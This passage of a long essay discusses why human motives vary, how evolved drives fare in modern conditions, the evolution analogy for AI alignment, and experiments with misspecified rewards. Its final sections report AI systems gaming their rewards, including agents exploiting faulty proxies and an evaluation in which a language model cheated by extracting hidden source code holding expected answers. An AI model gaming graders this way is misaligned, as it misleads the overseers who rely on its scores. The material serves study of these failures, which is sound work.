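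Selection can also act in opposite directions within one human population. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, combined the small effects of many genetic variants into scores that predict traits such as education and earnings. In Britain, people with higher scores for these two traits generally had fewer children, but among older parents, those with higher scores had more.

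Selection that changes direction slows the loss of variation but does not always prevent it. Suppose fast birds multiply by 1.2 in poor years and by 0.8 in good ones, slow birds do the opposite, and the years alternate. After two years, both types have multiplied by 0.96, so neither has gained on the other. But if slow birds become rare by chance, this pattern of selection does not make them common again.

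The third explanation, an advantage for rare types, does bring them back, as in the hawk–dove game. Fruit fly larvae provide good experimental evidence for this. "Rovers" travel further for food than "sitters", largely because of a single gene. In 2007 Mark Fitzpatrick, Marla Sokolowski and colleagues raised the two types together on scarce food and found that each survived best when it was in the minority. Nobody has shown this for human personality. If it applies there, a treatment that was harmless for one patient might have worse effects when millions of people took it.

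The last explanation is that different temperaments suit faster or slower lives. A bold animal that raises four young a year for two years leaves as many offspring as a shy one that raises two a year for four years. Daniel Nettle applied a similar idea to people in *The Evolution of Personality Variation in Humans and Other Animals* (2006), arguing that each of the five broad dimensions of personality that psychologists use has advantages and disadvantages. Extraverts, for example, report more sexual partners but more stays in hospital. Conscientious people tend to live longer but may miss immediate opportunities.

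The animal evidence for this trade-off is weak, since Moiron and colleagues found that riskier animals in the wild lived longer. Differences in condition could hide a trade-off, just as people who own expensive houses often own expensive cars. A well-fed animal can both take risks and recover from them. But field studies that measured selection through two routes, such as survival and mating, also show little of a trade-off. Kingsolver and Diamond found that selection acted in the same direction through both routes in 57 per cent of cases and almost exactly cancelled in only 2 per cent. *Staying Alive* (Warrington, van der Marel and colleagues, 2025) followed female ground squirrels for ten years and found that behaviour was related to survival but not to reproductive success, which doesn't fit a trade-off between the two.

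Trade-offs can also occur between the sexes. Sanjak and colleagues found that shorter women and taller men had slightly more children. Ruzicka, Holman and Connallon (2022), in *Polygenic signals of sex differences in selection in humans*, found signs across the genome that selection acts differently on women and men. Variants that help one sex and harm the other can persist for a long time.

Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller compared several of these explanations in *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (2007). They concluded that mutation best explains differences in intelligence, because lower intelligence is rarely an advantage. For differences in personality, they favoured an explanation based on selection that varies between environments, particularly social ones, because no temperament is best in all of them.

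Later genetic data suggest that mutation plays a larger part in personality differences than researchers had expected. If selection keeps several versions of a gene in circulation, those versions should usually be common. In 2012 Karin Verweij and colleagues studied more than 8,000 people and found that common variants explained only 7.2 per cent of the variation in personality on average. People whose parents were more closely related also tended to have less socially desirable scores, which would be expected if harmful mutations affect personality. In 2016 Penke and Jokela reviewed the newer evidence and still favoured varying selection as the explanation for personality differences.

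The evidence favours a combination of these two explanations. Mutation keeps adding small differences, and selection removes them slowly because it is weak on average and favours different temperaments in different places. An advantage for rare types may also help maintain differences in some species. The idea of a fixed trade-off between fast and slow lives has the least support. For the narrow-range claim, this means selection has probably not pushed ordinary people's drives strongly towards a single best setting. We can infer much less from this about settings that no living person has.

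### How dangerous is BASE jumping?

Koene gives extreme sports as an example of behaviour that hardly seems optimal for survival. BASE jumpers parachute from buildings, antennas, spans (bridges) and earth (cliffs), and few sports are more dangerous. Over eleven years at Kjerag, a Norwegian mountain with high cliffs, one jump in 2,317 ended in death and one in 254 caused a non-fatal injury.

At that rate, someone who makes 50 jumps a year has about a 2 per cent chance of dying each year, and a 19 per cent chance over ten years. The yearly chance for a 30-year-old man in a rich country is normally around 0.1 per cent. Worldwide figures also suggest about 2 per cent a year for jumpers. Healio's *Most BASE jumping injuries found to be severe* (2014) describes the 102 jumpers in one study as about a tenth of all those in the world, which implies a total of roughly 1,000. The sport had about 20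 recorded deaths a year between 2007 and 2017. This estimate is rough because the number of jumpers was growing.

Suppose a man jumps 50 times a year from the age of 25 and would otherwise have two children in his early thirties. Six years of jumping give him about a 12 per cent chance of dying first, which reduces his expected number of children from 2 to about 1.76. That is a large reduction by the standards of natural selection, and if the taste for jumping were heritable and had no other effects, it would become rarer over the generations. But the risk is far lower than the near-certain death beyond the edge of a cliff-shaped landscape. The reduction could also be smaller if the same taste for risk makes people more attractive as partners. Counting jumpers' children would help to settle this, but nobody seems to have done so.

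The danger also depends on how a person acts on the motive. In 2023 the United States Parachute Association counted 10 deaths in about 3.65 million skydives, or one in 365,000. Someone who loves falling through the air can jump from a plane at less than a hundredth of the risk per jump. The figures measure the danger of only one way of satisfying a taste for risk, and many people with an equally strong taste may race, climb or start businesses instead.

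Extreme sports are therefore a weaker counterexample than Koene suggests, because the people who practise them die at measurably higher rates. Still, most of them live for years with a motive that regularly puts them in serious danger, which would be surprising if the survivable range were very narrow.

### The people who are missing

A defender of the narrow-range claim can reply that researchers measure only survivors. People whose drives were too far from normal may have died young or never been born, and selection in earlier generations removed many of the genes that would have produced such people. Ordinary variation would then lie well inside the limits for survival, and those limits could still be close to the normal range.

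Suppose a drive makes no difference to fitness within four standard deviations of the average, but anyone further out dies in childhood. Only about one child in 16,000 would fall outside these limits. A survey of 5,000 adults would show no relationship between the drive and fitness. Even a survey of every adult in the country would not reveal the limits, because nobody beyond them would have survived to take part. Yet surgery that shifted an average patient's drive by six standard deviations would be fatal.

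There is good evidence that such a filter can hide selection. Very small and very large babies used to die much more often than others, so birth weight is a standard example of stabilising selection. Yet Sanjak and colleagues found no evidence of stabilising selection on birth weight in men and only marginal evidence in women. Their analysis included only women over 45 and men over 50, so it left out everyone who had died as a baby. Kingsolver and Diamond note a similar problem in field studies, which cannot detect selection that happens before a trait appears.

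But childhood deaths cannot explain much of the missing variation in rich countries today. More than 99% of babies born in England reach adulthood, and most of the rest die of conditions such as extreme prematurity or cancer. Drives can hardly kill anyone before birth, though a mutation that alters a drive may also damage the embryo in another way. So the reply has to rest mainly on past selection, which may have removed variants that would have produced more extreme people.

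If the reply is correct and ordinary variation lies well inside the limits, a change that leaves a person within the range of living people is probably safe, even if it is large for that person. Moving someone from two standard deviations below average in sociability to two above would be a change of four standard deviations, yet about one person in 44 is already at least that sociable. The remaining danger would come from unusual combinations of drives and from changes beyond the existing range. Koene's warning that most modifications could endanger survival would hold only if the limits were much closer to ordinary variation.

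A defender of the claim must also say in advance where the limits of the range are. Otherwise every healthy eccentric can be counted as inside it, and no observation could be evidence against the claim.

Genetic data can show some of what selection removes. In 2016 Monkol Lek, Daniel MacArthur and colleagues compared the number of mutations in the genes of 60,706 people with the number expected by chance. In 3,230 genes, variants that disable the gene were almost entirely missing, presumably because most people who inherited them had died early or had few children. Many of these genes do basic work in cells, so the absence of these variants does not show that selection removed them because they altered motivation. The causes of extreme traits are also worth studying. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* examines the genetics of people at the ends of the range. Someone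 whose extreme drive comes from one powerful mutation may be a better guide to the effects of surgery than someone whose drive comes from many variants with small effects.

Family studies could measure deaths more directly. A parent with one copy of a variant has a 50 per cent chance of passing it on to each child. If only 40 per cent of the living adult children had inherited it, carriers would have survived at two-thirds the rate of siblings without it. Researchers could make this comparison in newborns and again in adults, for variants known to affect fear, appetite or the desire for company. A shortage of carriers at birth would suggest damage in the womb, while one that appeared later could come from the drive itself.

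A second study would measure temperament in infancy and follow everyone until they died or finished having children. It would need either a huge number of families or a place where many children still die, because in a rich country even a harmful temperament might cause too few deaths to detect. Neither study could examine drives that no mutation has ever produced.

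## Evolved motives in modern conditions, and what they imply for AI

Over the past two centuries, human genes have hardly changed, while food, medicine, work and contraception have changed enormously. This is close to the reverse of an experiment nobody can run, in which a large group of people would be given new drives in the same environment. The fitness landscape changed while people stayed in roughly the same place on it. If the survivable range of motives were very narrow, old motives in the new environment should have been nearly as dangerous as new motives in the old one.

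This is a poor experiment, because many things changed at once and no comparison group kept the old conditions. But it covers billions of people, and survival and reproduction moved in opposite directions. The first two rows below come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. The adult obesity figures come from a 2024 study by the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, a worldwide network of health researchers.

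| World figure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 46 years (1950) | 73 years (2024) |
| Births per woman | 4.9 (1950) | 2.25 (2024) |
| Women with obesity | 8.8% (1990) | 18.5% (2022) |
| Men with obesity | 4.8% (1990) | 14.0% (2022) |

### Longer lives

Most of the 27 extra years come from clean water, vaccines, antibiotics and a steadier food supply, so they do not show that human motives suit modern life. Motives could have become somewhat worse at protecting people while medicine more than compensated. But motives cannot have become deadly on a large scale. Our ancestors never had to judge the speed of a lorry, yet the World Health Organization estimates that road crashes killed only about 15 people in 100,000 in 2021. Suicide killed about 9 in 100,000, which brings the total to roughly one person in 4,000 a year.

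In the Lifeboat Foundation essay, Koene argues that long life is a new condition for the human mind, with its own survival challenges to which behaviour has to adapt. This is only partly right, because some people have always lived to old age. In 2007 the anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan compared death records from several hunter-gatherer groups and found that adults most often died at around 72. Life expectancy at birth was only 21 to 37 years because so many children died. The new condition is that most people now reach old age, and many live to 85 or 95.

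Selection can have done little to tune motives for old age, since few people reached it and hardly any of them were still having children, though some helped to raise grandchildren. Some drives, such as thirst, weaken with age. In 1984 Paddy Phillips and colleagues kept seven healthy men aged about 70 and seven young men without water for 24 hours. The older men felt less thirsty afterwards and drank less, although their bodies needed the water at least as much. Weaker thirst is one reason heatwaves are so dangerous for old people.

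But a weak sense of thirst rarely kills anyone who drinks with every meal or is brought drinks by someone else. Suicide rates are highest among the old in many countries, but even there they are nearly always below one in 1,000 a year. The extra decades of life are therefore modest evidence for Koene's objection, since people can live for a long time with drives that selection barely tuned for their age, at least when habit and other people compensate for weak drives.

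### Appetite where food is plentiful

Hunger works less well in modern conditions. Gresham College's *Hunger and satiety in the 21st century* notes that fast food, petrol and central heating have been around for only about 50 years, so bodies have had very little time to cope with a massive change. Sterling dates the start of the change earlier, to the steam engine, which used heat to do work that muscles had done before.

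A small trial shows that the food supply alone can quickly change how much people eat, even when their drives stay the same. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a research hospital for four weeks. They ate ultra-processed food, such as packaged snacks and ready meals, for two weeks and minimally processed food for the other two. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. On the ultra-processed diet they ate about 500 more calories a day and gained almost a kilogram.

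People who eat such an excess eventually stop gaining weight, because a heavier body uses more energy. Hall also estimates that each extra kilogram eventually needs about 24 calories a day to maintain, so someone who permanently eats 240 calories more than before will level off about 10 kilograms heavier. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, very palatable food likewise shifts the level at which an animal settles, but only by a limited amount.

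The harm from obesity is real but gradual. In 2009 the Prospective Studies Collaboration pooled data on 900,000 adults and found that moderate obesity shortened life by two to four years, and extreme obesity by eight to ten. Hunger still keeps most people who have food from starving, but it no longer keeps body weight within healthy limits. Many people also spend years trying and failing to lose weight, so hunger works against their own aims well before it threatens their lives. The fall in births shows, however, that reproduction can depart much further from what selection once favoured without shortening anyone's life.

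### Fewer births

Comparing birth rates across history requires accounting for child mortality. In 2013 Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson estimated from historical records that nearly half of all children used to die before puberty, with a similar figure for hunter-gatherers. A mother then needed about four births to raise two adults. Two surviving children per woman must have been close to the long-run average, because the human population grew extremely slowly for most of its history. Today the average woman in the world has 2.25 births, and about 5 per cent of children die before adulthood. That leaves 2.1 survivors per woman, about as many as her distant ancestors raised.

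*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) explains, however, that in the demographic transition deaths decline first while births stay almost constant, so the population grows very fast. Malthus lived at the start of this phase in Britain and took it for a general law. The world's population has grown from 2.5 billion in 1950 to more than 8 billion now. For several generations, then, old motives in new conditions produced far more descendants than before.

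Births have since fallen below the number needed to replace the parents in more than half of all countries. South Korea had 0.75 births per woman in 2024. At that rate, each generation is about 36 per cent as large as its parents' generation and 13 per cent as large as its grandparents'. This is self-defeating in the sense that it leaves fewer descendants, although South Koreans live for more than 80 years on average.

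In *Against Nature*, Pinker asks why people who descend from successful reproducers use contraception, adopt other people's children or take vows of celibacy. Part of the answer is that sexual desire used to lead to children whether or not anyone wanted them, and reliable contraception now lets people avoid this. But contraceptive technology cannot be the whole explanation, because French couples began having smaller families in the late eighteenth century, mostly by withdrawal, long before the pill.

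The wish for children is separate from the wish for sex, and it still promotes reproduction more reliably in modern conditions. Some couples go through years of fertility treatment to have a baby. In a 2025 survey by the United Nations Population Fund in 14 countries, almost one adult in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and money was the reason people gave most often. A small family lowers these people's fitness and also defeats their own aims, which it doesn't do for someone who wanted only one child.

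Selection has not stopped either, because people who want large families pass on whatever genes contribute to that wish. Suppose women in a country average 1.5 children with a standard deviation of 1.3, and a tenth of the variation is heritable in the way that matters for selection. The average then rises in the first generation by

0.1 × 1.3² / 1.5 ≈ 0.11 children.

If nothing else changed, fertility would take six or seven generations, or about two centuries, to return to 2.1 children per woman. So low fertility need not end in extinction, even if nobody's motives changed within their lifetime. This is not a forecast, because culture changes much faster.

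### The argument from evolution to AI

Some researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, see a warning in these facts. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it so that it scores better on some measure. Selection also changed brains repeatedly, and the measure was fitness. As a result, people want food, sex, friends and music, and when they learned how to have sex without having children, they did. A network trained on one measure might likewise come to pursue other things that matched the measure only during training.

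Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, gave an influential account of how this happened. He imagines a creature that cares only about its genes and would give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good. Such a creature seems possible, but animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could reason about its descendants. When human ancestors became able to plan, it was much simpler for planning to serve the existing rewards than for selection to rebuild the whole system around a new goal. Selection for genetic fitness alone therefore left people with "a thousand shards of desire". Yudkowsky is glad of this, since he would not want to live in a world of creatures that cared only about reproducing.

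In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their example is that humans evolved a taste for energy-rich food, then invented sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured could hardly have predicted sucralose, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the aims of a trained AI to be just as hard to predict.

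In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to kindness. They suggest that early humans used their own brains as a model to predict one another, and that wincing at someone else's injury began as a side effect. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people some other way and may never acquire that reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares also note how much people's values differ. This variety would reassure someone considering brain surgery, because it shows that people can survive with many different temperaments, but it would alarm an engineer who wanted every copy of a product to have the same aims.

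Evolution consistently favoured one outcome but produced people who pursue others. This single case refutes the idea that training on a goal always instils that goal, but it does not show how often or how badly training fails. Critics of the argument question whether people have really strayed far from what selection favoured, and whether AI training is enough like evolution for that to matter.

### Have people really strayed?

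Kaj Sotala argues that fitness was never a fixed target of selection. He gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. Of her 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. She breeds from all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third, and each chosen moth passes on 100 gene copies. The 120 pale variants become 5,400, a fitness of 45 each, while the 80 dark variants become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two fitness figures only measure how strongly she did so. *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and likewise treats each as a measure of the intensity of selection.

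In nature, the trait that selection favours keeps changing. Sotala describes bacteria that gain an advantage by making a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Once only bacteria with the antidote are left, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin advantageous again. Sotala concludes that we should expect minds to pursue the particular things selection favoured in their ancestors, such as caring for children, and that people still do.

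One reply is that a program learning Go also changes its tactics as its opponents improve, even though it is always rewarded for winning. Sotala answers that this reward always shapes the program's play towards winning positions, whereas selection favours opposite traits in bacteria at different times. Both sides would predict the same gene frequencies, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the word "target". Sotala's claim about motives has more substance, because it can be checked against how people behave.

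Sotala argues that people evolved to weigh having children against other things they value, and that they still do. On this view, contraception did not suddenly set people against their evolved goals. Parents have always had ways to limit their families, including infanticide and neglect, and foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have fewer than farmers, for whom they are useful. He also cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of adults neither had nor wanted children, so most people had not rejected parenthood.

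The early French decline in births fits this account. But infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, since a mother who kills a newborn has already borne the burden and danger of pregnancy. And some modern opportunities to reproduce have nothing to do with how people weigh up family life. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have about 1,000 biological children. Other men could greatly increase their fitness in the same way but don't care to. Sotala answers that sperm banks did not exist when human motives evolved, so selection never favoured an interest in them. That is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry precisely about how trained minds behave when they meet options that did not exist during training.

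dynomight tries to separate two possible failures. Selection might have given people the wrong set of smaller goals, or people might have stopped pursuing goals that were right. He takes seven goals from psychology, including safety, friendship, status and parenting, and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each, from 6 out of 10 for friendship to 10 for status. The average is 8.2, but he made up the scores, so it measures only his impression. The distinction is still useful. Indifference to sperm banks is a failure of the first kind, because none of the seven goals covers donating sperm. Low birth rates look more like the second kind, since many people could have another child if they cared more about parenting than about other things.

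The lesson for AI developers depends on what they wanted from training. A company that trained a system to be polite because it wanted politeness itself would be pleased if the system stayed polite in new situations. If the company used politeness as a stand-in for making customers better off, lasting politeness would not reassure it that customers were benefiting. Sotala is right that evolved drives have survived a huge change in conditions, but their effects on fitness have held up much less well.

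### The pursuit of status

The desire for social status seems to have lasted better than most evolved goals. Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* starts from the fact that people everywhere learn what earns respect in their own community, whether money, scientific papers or skill at a computer game. They then make plans lasting decades to obtain it, in careers their ancestors could not have imagined. Tyre later called the essay badly written and restated its point more narrowly. He had believed that selection could only attach desires to things close to the senses, such as sweetness or smooth skin, and so could not make people want something as abstract as fitness. Status is abstract too, so abstractness is at best an incomplete explanation of why people do not want fitness itself.

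He contrasts the desire for status with sexual attraction. A man may find a woman just as attractive after learning that she is infertile, which suggests that he responds to visible signs of fertility and not to fertility itself. The desire for status is not tied to a fixed list of signs, since people seek a good reputation even on internet forums where nobody sees anyone else's face.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's reward circuits for AI safety, replied that the senses may still be involved. He proposes that the brain gives a reward when other people seem to feel good about us. This response begins with faces and voices, then spreads to similar situations such as messages on a screen, and it could produce most status-seeking. But it depends on "I am happy" and "you are happy" sharing a concept, and Byrnes sees no way to extend it to an arbitrary concept such as genetic fitness.

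Another problem is that nobody defined status before looking at what people pursue. If our ancestors had evolved to seek something slightly different, we might now call that status and be impressed by how precisely people pursue it. One commenter observes that he did not start seeking grooming when he learned that it marks rank among some primates. Fitness, by contrast, has a definition that does not depend on what people want, so we can check whether they pursue it.

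Tyre's narrower point holds despite these objections. People plan for years around a goal that no single sensation defines, and they recognise it in places their ancestors never saw. But the goal has lasted better in modern environments than the reproductive benefits for which selection favoured it. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that in Britain, people whose genes predict more education and higher earnings generally have fewer children.

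### How different is training from evolution?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the way human abilities leapt ahead of biological evolution gives no reason to expect AI abilities to suddenly leap ahead while safety methods stop working. He says the comparison fails because brains learn far faster than genes change. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies, and the genes change only slightly between generations. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, through speech and later writing, culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

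Developers do not train AI by letting a system learn for billions of steps, deleting it and then making one small change to the design of the next. Pope's example of a two-level training method used only 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner level as in the outer, and later work showed that the inner level was almost unnecessary. AI therefore could not make a comparable sudden gain by starting to keep learning that was previously wasted. Pope accepts that progress could still speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data, and he thinks collecting their own data poses the greater risk to their values.

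Pope also rejects the idea that people were trained on the savannah and then released into cities. A girl born in Seoul learns from her own rewards in Seoul. She and a forager's daughter have almost the same reward system but grew up in different places, so he compares their different behaviour to the results of two separate training runs, rather than to one trained mind going astray in new surroundings.

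This is a good point about upbringing, but new options also reach adults. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and within five years about six million women were taking it. Many had grown up, and often had several pregnancies, before it was available. Pope could answer that they had always wanted fewer children and the pill only helped them. But a hidden difference between a mind's aims and its training would look the same when it first had a chance to show. Developers also reuse reward functions in new settings, so two separate runs that give different results from the same rewards are relevant to them. Pope's argument against a sudden leap modelled on human history is strong, but he goes too far in concluding that evolution provides no evidence at all about misplaced goals.

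Byrnes questions the comparison from another side. In Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system that can understand and work on new problems about as widely as a person can. He says the analogy with evolution holds only if three things are true together:

- An automatic outer process, such as training, searches for an inner program.
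- The outer process does most of the real design work.
- The inner program is intelligent without further help from the outer process.

Byrnes doubts that AGI will meet all three conditions. Engineers who built flying machines borrowed ideas from birds but did not breed machines for thousands of generations. People also wrote every successful learning method themselves. He therefore prefers to compare the human genome to the program that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training of an AI, an adult to the trained system, and evolution to the engineers.

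Byrnes wrote when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and later models fit his three conditions better than his argument suggests. Training sets billions of numbers that engineers mostly cannot interpret, and those numbers usually stay fixed while the finished model answers questions. Byrnes could still be right if AGI turns out to need continual learning. But his own comparison is not very reassuring, because in it engineers have to write the rewards that the genome supplies in people. He expects very difficult problems with an AI's goals either way.

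The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, by contrast, thinks AI researchers should study evolution more closely. He compares the relationship between genes and brains to the one people will have with superintelligent machines, because in both cases something slow and simple depends on something much cleverer to serve its interests. An early sea creature whose brain rewarded it for swimming towards large animals with sharp teeth would have learned to seek out predators and been eaten. The lineages that survived had many separate rewards, for feeding, mating, avoiding infection and so on. Miller argues that a single measure of fitness would have been too slow to learn from and too easy for rivals, or the animal itself, to exploit. He therefore distrusts plans to control AI with one master reward.

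Miller also warns that evolution succeeded only after countless animals had died, and that people won't have so many attempts. Byrnes objects that the death toll doesn't show how hard the problem is, because evolution uses trial and error even on problems an engineer could solve quickly. Miller also counts extinct species as failures, but a species can die out because the climate changed, even if its motives were working well. His better lesson is that several limited rewards may be safer than one grand one, though he draws it from animals that could not inspect or redesign their own reward systems.

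### Aims that differ and limits that are narrow

Nearly all of this dispute is about tuning, meaning whether a mind ends up wanting what its makers or its ancestors' circumstances favoured. Both sides' views are compatible with either a narrow or a wide range of survivable behaviour. Men who do not donate to sperm banks forgo a great deal of reproductive fitness and still live to old age, so a very large gap between motives and fitness is compatible with survival. Yudkowsky's account of human desires therefore does not support the narrow-range hypothesis.

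One passage in *Thou Art Godshatter* gives a reason to expect a wide range. Yudkowsky argues that an animal without a separate drive to eat would still eat if it could plan, wanted something that required being alive, and knew that it needed food. The better a mind is at planning, the fewer built-in drives it needs to stay alive. Humans are only moderately good at this. Old people can drink on a schedule, but Paul Brand's patients kept injuring themselves even though they knew they were doing it.

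A machine that planned more reliably might survive with almost any aim, which would make the worry behind the analogy more serious. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that only a small share of the possible aims of a superhuman AI would be good for people. This is a different kind of narrowness, because an AI with one of the other aims would do well itself while harming everyone else. Data on birth rates, body weights and life expectancy cannot test their claim.

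## Experiments with misspecified rewards in AI systems

An engineer can deliberately give a learning program a faulty reward and measure the damage, which nobody could do with a person. If only a narrow range of reward functions led to acceptable behaviour, even small faults should usually make behaviour unacceptable. Most AI systems have no body to keep alive, so researchers judge their behaviour by the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The program actually learns from a proxy reward, which fails if the program can score well on it while scoring badly on the true reward.

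### Treating a means as an end

Designers often reward a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains why this can turn out far worse than expected. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) contains the proofs and an example with only three states.

Suppose a robot waits at a gate that has a 1 per cent chance of opening at each step. Beyond the gate is a ladder, where the robot loses 1 point per step. From the ladder it can go to a treasure worth 100 points and then return to the gate, or it can stay on the ladder. A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 at the gate, one on the ladder and one at the treasure. The robot earns 99 points per round, or 0.97 per step.

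Now suppose the designer, knowing that the ladder leads to the treasure, gives the robot 5 points for each step on the ladder instead of taking 1 away.

| What the robot does in the long run | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the gate | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps going round | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays on the ladder | −1 | 5 |

A robot that maximises the proxy climbs onto the ladder and never leaves. By the true reward, nothing it could do would be worse.

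The range of harmless rewards for the ladder is wide but lopsided. With these numbers, any value between −100 and 0.99 leads to the best behaviour. The correct value is −1, so the designer could set the reward almost 99 points too low without harm, but not even 2 points too high. Nesse's cliff-edged traits are similarly dangerous in one direction. The upper limit also depends on the environment. If the gate opened with a probability of 10 per cent, a round would take 12 steps and earn 8.75 proxy points per step, so a ladder reward of 5 would do no harm.

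Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion of means and ends by a number β between 0 and 1:

proxy = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

The value of a state reflects how much more reward than usual the robot can expect to collect from there if it behaves as well as possible. If the gate's value is set to 0, the ladder's is about 97 and the treasure's about 99, because the ladder is only one step from the treasure. With β = 0.03, the proxy reward for the ladder is −0.97 + 2.91 = 1.94, which is enough for the robot to get stuck. The robot starts getting stuck at about β = 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, the robot gets stuck if the treasure is large enough and the wait long enough. Their theorem covers only this example, and they doubt that real reward functions fit the formula exactly.

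The shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell avoid the trap, because a robot that stayed on the ladder would gain nothing from them.

The same confusion can arise when nobody writes the reward by hand. Developers often train a reward model, a program that learns to score behaviour from people's choices between short recordings. The usual method assumes that people judge only what happens within each recording. But someone who sees a robot walk towards a treasure will probably prefer that recording to one in which it walks away, even though it reaches no treasure in either. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, with unlimited data the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. The ladder would then earn almost as much as the treasure. With longer recordings, the method learns a mixture of value and reward.

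In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained agents to play video games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a method that estimates reward and value separately, but they suspect that separating them perfectly may be too difficult.

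An animal whose reward system favours food as well as offspring is in a similar position to the robot. Offspring are rare and take weeks or months to produce, while the animal can return every day to food, which is a means to producing them. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, satiety stops animals from eating for ever, and the same kind of limit would stop the robot from staying on the ladder. If the ladder gave 5 points on the first step of each visit and nothing afterwards, staying there would earn almost nothing per step, compared with 1.03 points for going round. Without that limit, the robot stays on the ladder much as some of Olds's rats stayed at the lever.

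### When a better learner does worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward. With five of the nine, behaviour became worse as measured by the true reward, and in four of these cases it changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

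In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled join a motorway, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the drivers already on the motorway no longer had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck on the slip road.

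The other four rewards did not cause this harm. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane in the air while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and scored more because they passed more checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that let them stop the plane at the start and stay safe.

These results count against the idea that any fault in a reward is ruinous. But Pan and colleagues chose the nine rewards by hand, so four in nine is not an estimate of the share of faulty rewards that are harmless. A faulty reward that seems harmless can also become harmful with more training. In their main comparison, the researchers counted too small a penalty for jerky movement in Riverraid as harmless, but when they trained an agent with this fault for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell.

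The same reward function can be acceptable for one learner and not for another, as could happen with two networks in the slip-road experiment that differed only in size. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that the best reward for their simulated bird compensated for its poor memory. A reward that worked well in tests of one AI model may therefore fail in the next, more capable model, with little warning.

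*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimise a proxy before it stops helping. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against the proxy models. The answers' quality, as scored by the gold model, rose at first and then fell.

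In the simplest method, the language model writes many answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then roughly follows

gold score = d(a − bd).

Here d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original language model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero when d = 10.

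*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more training data can reduce overoptimization. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the same rise and fall occurs in methods that use no separate reward model.

The horizontal axis of this curve shows how hard the developers optimise, not which reward they use, so the curve differs from stabilising selection despite its similar shape. The same proxy is useful at d = 5 and worthless at d = 10. Developers can therefore use a mediocre reward safely if they stop optimising in time, which requires an independent way to tell when true quality starts to fall.

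### Language models that cheat

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on many tasks, such as writing programs. A grader, often a program that runs tests on the answer, decides the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for example by tampering with the tests.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this behaviour in June 2026 while trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

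| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

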